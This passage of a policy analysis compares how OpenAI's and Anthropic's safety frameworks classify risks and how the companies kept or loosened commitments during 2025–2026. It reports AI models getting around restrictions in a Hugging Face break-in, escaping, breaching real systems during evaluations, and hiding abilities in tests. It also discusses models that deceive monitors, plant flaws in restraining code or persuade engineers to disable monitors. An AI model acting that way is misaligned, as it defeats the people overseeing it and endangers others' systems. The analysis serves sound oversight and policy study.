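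Speed worries OpenAI because new models could arrive faster than its staff can find and fix their dangers. If that work takes 10 weeks for each generation, staff would finish halfway to the next one at the old pace. At the new pace, two more generations would arrive before they had finished with the first. Any of those models might be able to help make a weapon or resist its overseers, and nobody would know yet. This concern depends on safety work speeding up less than the rest of the research. Safety work may keep up, though, because a model that can do research can also write tests and look for faults.

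The threshold itself describes no harm to anyone. The harm comes later, through another ability that the model or its successor gains, or through oversight that can't keep up. The same acceleration could also produce better vaccines and defences against hackers.

OpenAI makes self-improvement a Tracked Category, but on a plain reading of its rules, self-improvement belongs in the Research Categories. These include capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. OpenAI could answer that a Tracked Category only has to create a risk that meets the five criteria, none of which requires the risk to be direct. It could add that runaway progress threatens more than its safeguards, because people might permanently lose control of the system.

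That answer is reasonable, but OpenAI leaves out a better one. Self-improvement would happen inside the company, so if the developer doesn't watch for it, probably nobody will. Banks can stop a fraudulent payment and hospitals can treat the victims of an attack, but outsiders may not even know that a laboratory's research has sped up fivefold.

OpenAI has also kept the requirements light at High, the first level for self-improvement. A model at that level needs only stronger security controls, whereas a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse and misalignment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High in self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has not.

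OpenAI already tracks one uncertain, indirect danger with a threshold, a set of tests and a single safeguard. This weakens the argument that adding a danger must bring the framework's whole burden. OpenAI could add another danger on similar terms and require the more demanding measures only at a higher level.

### Other indirect harms that might qualify

The reasoning for tracking self-improvement amounts to a general rule that an ability should be tracked if it would make several severe harms more likely or weaken the means of preventing them. Taken alone, this rule would cover almost any ability. For example, an ability that causes unemployment could qualify, because unemployment can feed political unrest, which can contribute to a war that kills millions.

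A workable version must require that the path from the ability to the severe harm is short enough for a developer to describe with some confidence, and that testing the developer's own model reveals much of the danger. Self-improvement narrowly meets both conditions. Job losses do not, because they depend on what thousands of employers do with many companies' models.

The ability to undermine safeguards meets the criteria more easily than self-improvement does. If a model can deceive its monitors or plant flaws in the code that restrains it, every other protection becomes less reliable. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, would have a similar effect because OpenAI wouldn't know which protections it needed. OpenAI still keeps both on the research list.

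OpenAI can defend this by pointing out that a weak model that resists its safeguards does little damage, and that the framework already accounts for such behaviour once a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked area. But the same is true of self-improvement, which is dangerous mainly because of the other abilities a model gains. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the defence even harder to sustain, because it began with models getting around their restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

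Manipulation is harder to classify. The reasoning for tracking self-improvement also supports tracking manipulation of the people who oversee AI, but it gives much weaker support to tracking political persuasion. A model that could talk an engineer into switching off a monitor would weaken oversight directly, and a company could test for this with its own staff. Propaganda that erodes public trust might make the next pandemic deadlier, but that would take years and depend on much besides the model.

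The most serious omission might be helping a small group seize power. Such a seizure could disable the courts, elections and free press that normally correct a society's mistakes, perhaps permanently. But a developer would have difficulty deciding what to test, because planning a coup draws on ordinary skills such as logistics and writing, and the plotters' control of soldiers or police would matter more than the model's score. A Research Category would suit this danger better than a threshold.

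None of this supports including fraud, bias or bad advice in the framework, so anyone who wants them included has to argue from the harm these problems themselves cause.

### Commitments that the companies kept

Anthropic's first big test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not confirmed this. It kept its commitment and turned on stronger protections, including filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days earlier, however, it had made the commitment easier to keep by revising the RSP so that the security standard for such models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

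OpenAI also acted before it was certain when it announced restrictions on its work with Astra on 7 August 2026. It wrote that day that it had created its framework to guide what it would do when dangerous abilities emerged. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

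The added monitoring has its own rule for stopping work. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, much as it is when a model might have crossed a threshold.

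It is less clear how much of the slowdown the framework caused. OpenAI was dealing with two problems at once, and it says the two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The restrictions it announced on 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also missed the danger that led to the break-in. Monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, and Constantin reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

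OpenAI's compliance with its own rule for Critical models is also hard to verify. The framework describes a High standard for safeguards in an appendix, but not the Critical standard that OpenAI must specify before development can continue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in 2025. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. They may well have been good enough, but outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

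In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had made the update, and OpenAI released it on 3 September under the old version. OpenAI's statement was weaker than a promise, but it concerned the most dangerous level in the framework.

### Commitments that the companies loosened

The clearest case on the other side is version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which replaced promises about the company's own conduct with plans for itself and recommendations for the industry. Axios points out that the company gave up, among other promises, its promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them.

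Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but its conclusion depended on an argument it had written itself, whereas OpenAI had to take into account a threshold from the previous year.

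OpenAI also has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and then announce the change. It has announced no such change, which suggests that it has not yet used the clause. The clause can still matter because managers may plan around it.

Both escape routes exist because of competition. Neither company has said it needed them because its framework covered too many dangers. Anthropic's list of dangers was already short when it withdrew its promise, so a short list did not protect the promise from competitive pressure.

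Companies might have retreated sooner from frameworks that covered more risks, as supporters of a narrow scope could argue, but these cases can't show that because every framework in them was narrow. Companies held firm in some cases and retreated in others under much the same scope. They also differed in how they wrote their rules, how capable their models were, and whether those models had just broken into someone else's computers.

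Comparing OpenAI before and after it shortened its list in April 2025 doesn't help much either. While the longer list was in force, none of OpenAI's models was dangerous enough to require the costly safeguards, so the promises made under that list were easy to keep. If OpenAI had broken more promises after shortening the list, it could have been because its models had become more dangerous.

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, but did not announce that the model had crossed a new threshold. Apparently, a developer doesn't always need to list a risk in its framework to act firmly on it.

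Google DeepMind may eventually provide a better comparison, because it added manipulation to a framework that already covered weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose one of its models reaches the manipulation threshold and the company grants an exception. If the company then became more willing to grant exceptions for biological weapons, that would be evidence that adding risks to a framework weakens its handling of the others. If it stayed strict about weapons, the worry about scope creep would look overstated. Either result would be limited evidence, since it would come from a single company under its own pressures.

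### OpenAI's rewrite of the framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. That dating is a little unfair to version 2, which added the five criteria and the Research Categories in 2025. But those changes mostly concerned which dangers to cover, while the summer's problems were about what to do when a danger arrived and how early to act.

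The company's plans match those problems. OpenAI wants the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together "across training and deployment", and to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. OpenAI does not mention adding fraud, discrimination or manipulation. The rewrite will therefore probably extend the framework to more stages of a model's life but leave the list of harms mostly unchanged. Alignment might gain a larger role, which could mean promoting the category for models that undermine their safeguards, but OpenAI has not announced this.

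OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its framework by early December, and it still used the three Tracked Categories from 2025 when it assessed GPT-6.2 in November. On 18 November it published an account of its risk management, which covers similar topics to the planned rewrite but is not a new framework.

On 30 November, OpenAI published a more ambitious document, *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call in it for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal as an agreement among AI laboratories that would require safeguards before each step up in intelligence.

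If OpenAI wrote this idea into its framework, the scope could widen unexpectedly. Altman and Brockman want to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", and people could lose all of those gradually, without a deadly disaster. OpenAI's current definition of severe harm does not cover such a loss. For now, though, the document is a starting point for standards that other companies would have to share, and it does not commit OpenAI to a new threshold.

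### The commercial explanation

A less charitable explanation is that the limit suits the companies' business. Hardly any paying customers want to make nerve gas, so a developer loses almost no business by refusing such requests. A rule that could block a release because the model flatters users or makes them emotionally dependent would affect products that hundreds of millions of people use. And if a company set a limit for dangerous advice to suicidal users, then released a model that exceeded it, the victims' lawyers could use the framework against the company.

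Developers have not said that commercial interest limits what their frameworks cover, so the evidence is circumstantial. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when its models were already at "medium", the highest level its old rules allowed for a release. A rating one level higher could have delayed a flagship product, and a persuasive model is useful to anyone who sells things. The lack of a cyberattack threshold in Anthropic's RSP also fits this explanation, since the skills needed to find flaws in software overlap with the coding skills Anthropic sells.

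Events inside OpenAI offer weaker support. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Even if the Financial Times is right, the change affected the people who worked on catastrophic risks. It may show that the coming listing influenced how OpenAI organised its safety work, but it doesn't explain why the framework left out ordinary harms a year earlier.

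The commercial account does not easily explain why OpenAI kept cybersecurity and AI research on its list. Cybersecurity is close to its most valuable products, and its future products depend on AI research. A company that wanted a list that would never restrict its business would have left both out. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical in either area. The cybersecurity threshold interfered with its business in 2026, when OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

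When OpenAI chose the list in April 2025, it had good reason to expect these costs fairly soon, even if it couldn't have known how large they would be. None of its models had yet reached even High, but OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

A financial motive also poorly explains the decision to move nuclear weapons to the research list. The move opened no worthwhile market, and the difficulty of testing without classified information is a much better explanation.

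The liability argument is also weaker than it looks, because leaving a harm out of a voluntary framework doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over it. People whom a chatbot defames or misleads can sue whether or not the framework covers those harms. The company still benefits from the omission, since it avoids a new self-imposed obligation and the evidence that a missed threshold would create.

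Commercial interest therefore explains the treatment of persuasion better than it explains the list as a whole. It can also influence developers alongside their stated reasons. An executive may believe that pandemics deserve the strictest rules and still be relieved that those rules don't apply to the next ChatGPT update. In that case, the company would choose the risks on its list by severity, but commercial interest would affect how hard it looked for reasons to add more.

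OpenAI's next framework should provide better evidence, because the company now knows how much its thresholds constrain it. If it weakens the cybersecurity rules without showing that the danger has fallen, the commercial explanation will become much more convincing. If it keeps them and also sets a threshold for models that undermine their safeguards, it will be accepting a further restraint on the autonomous agents it most wants to sell.
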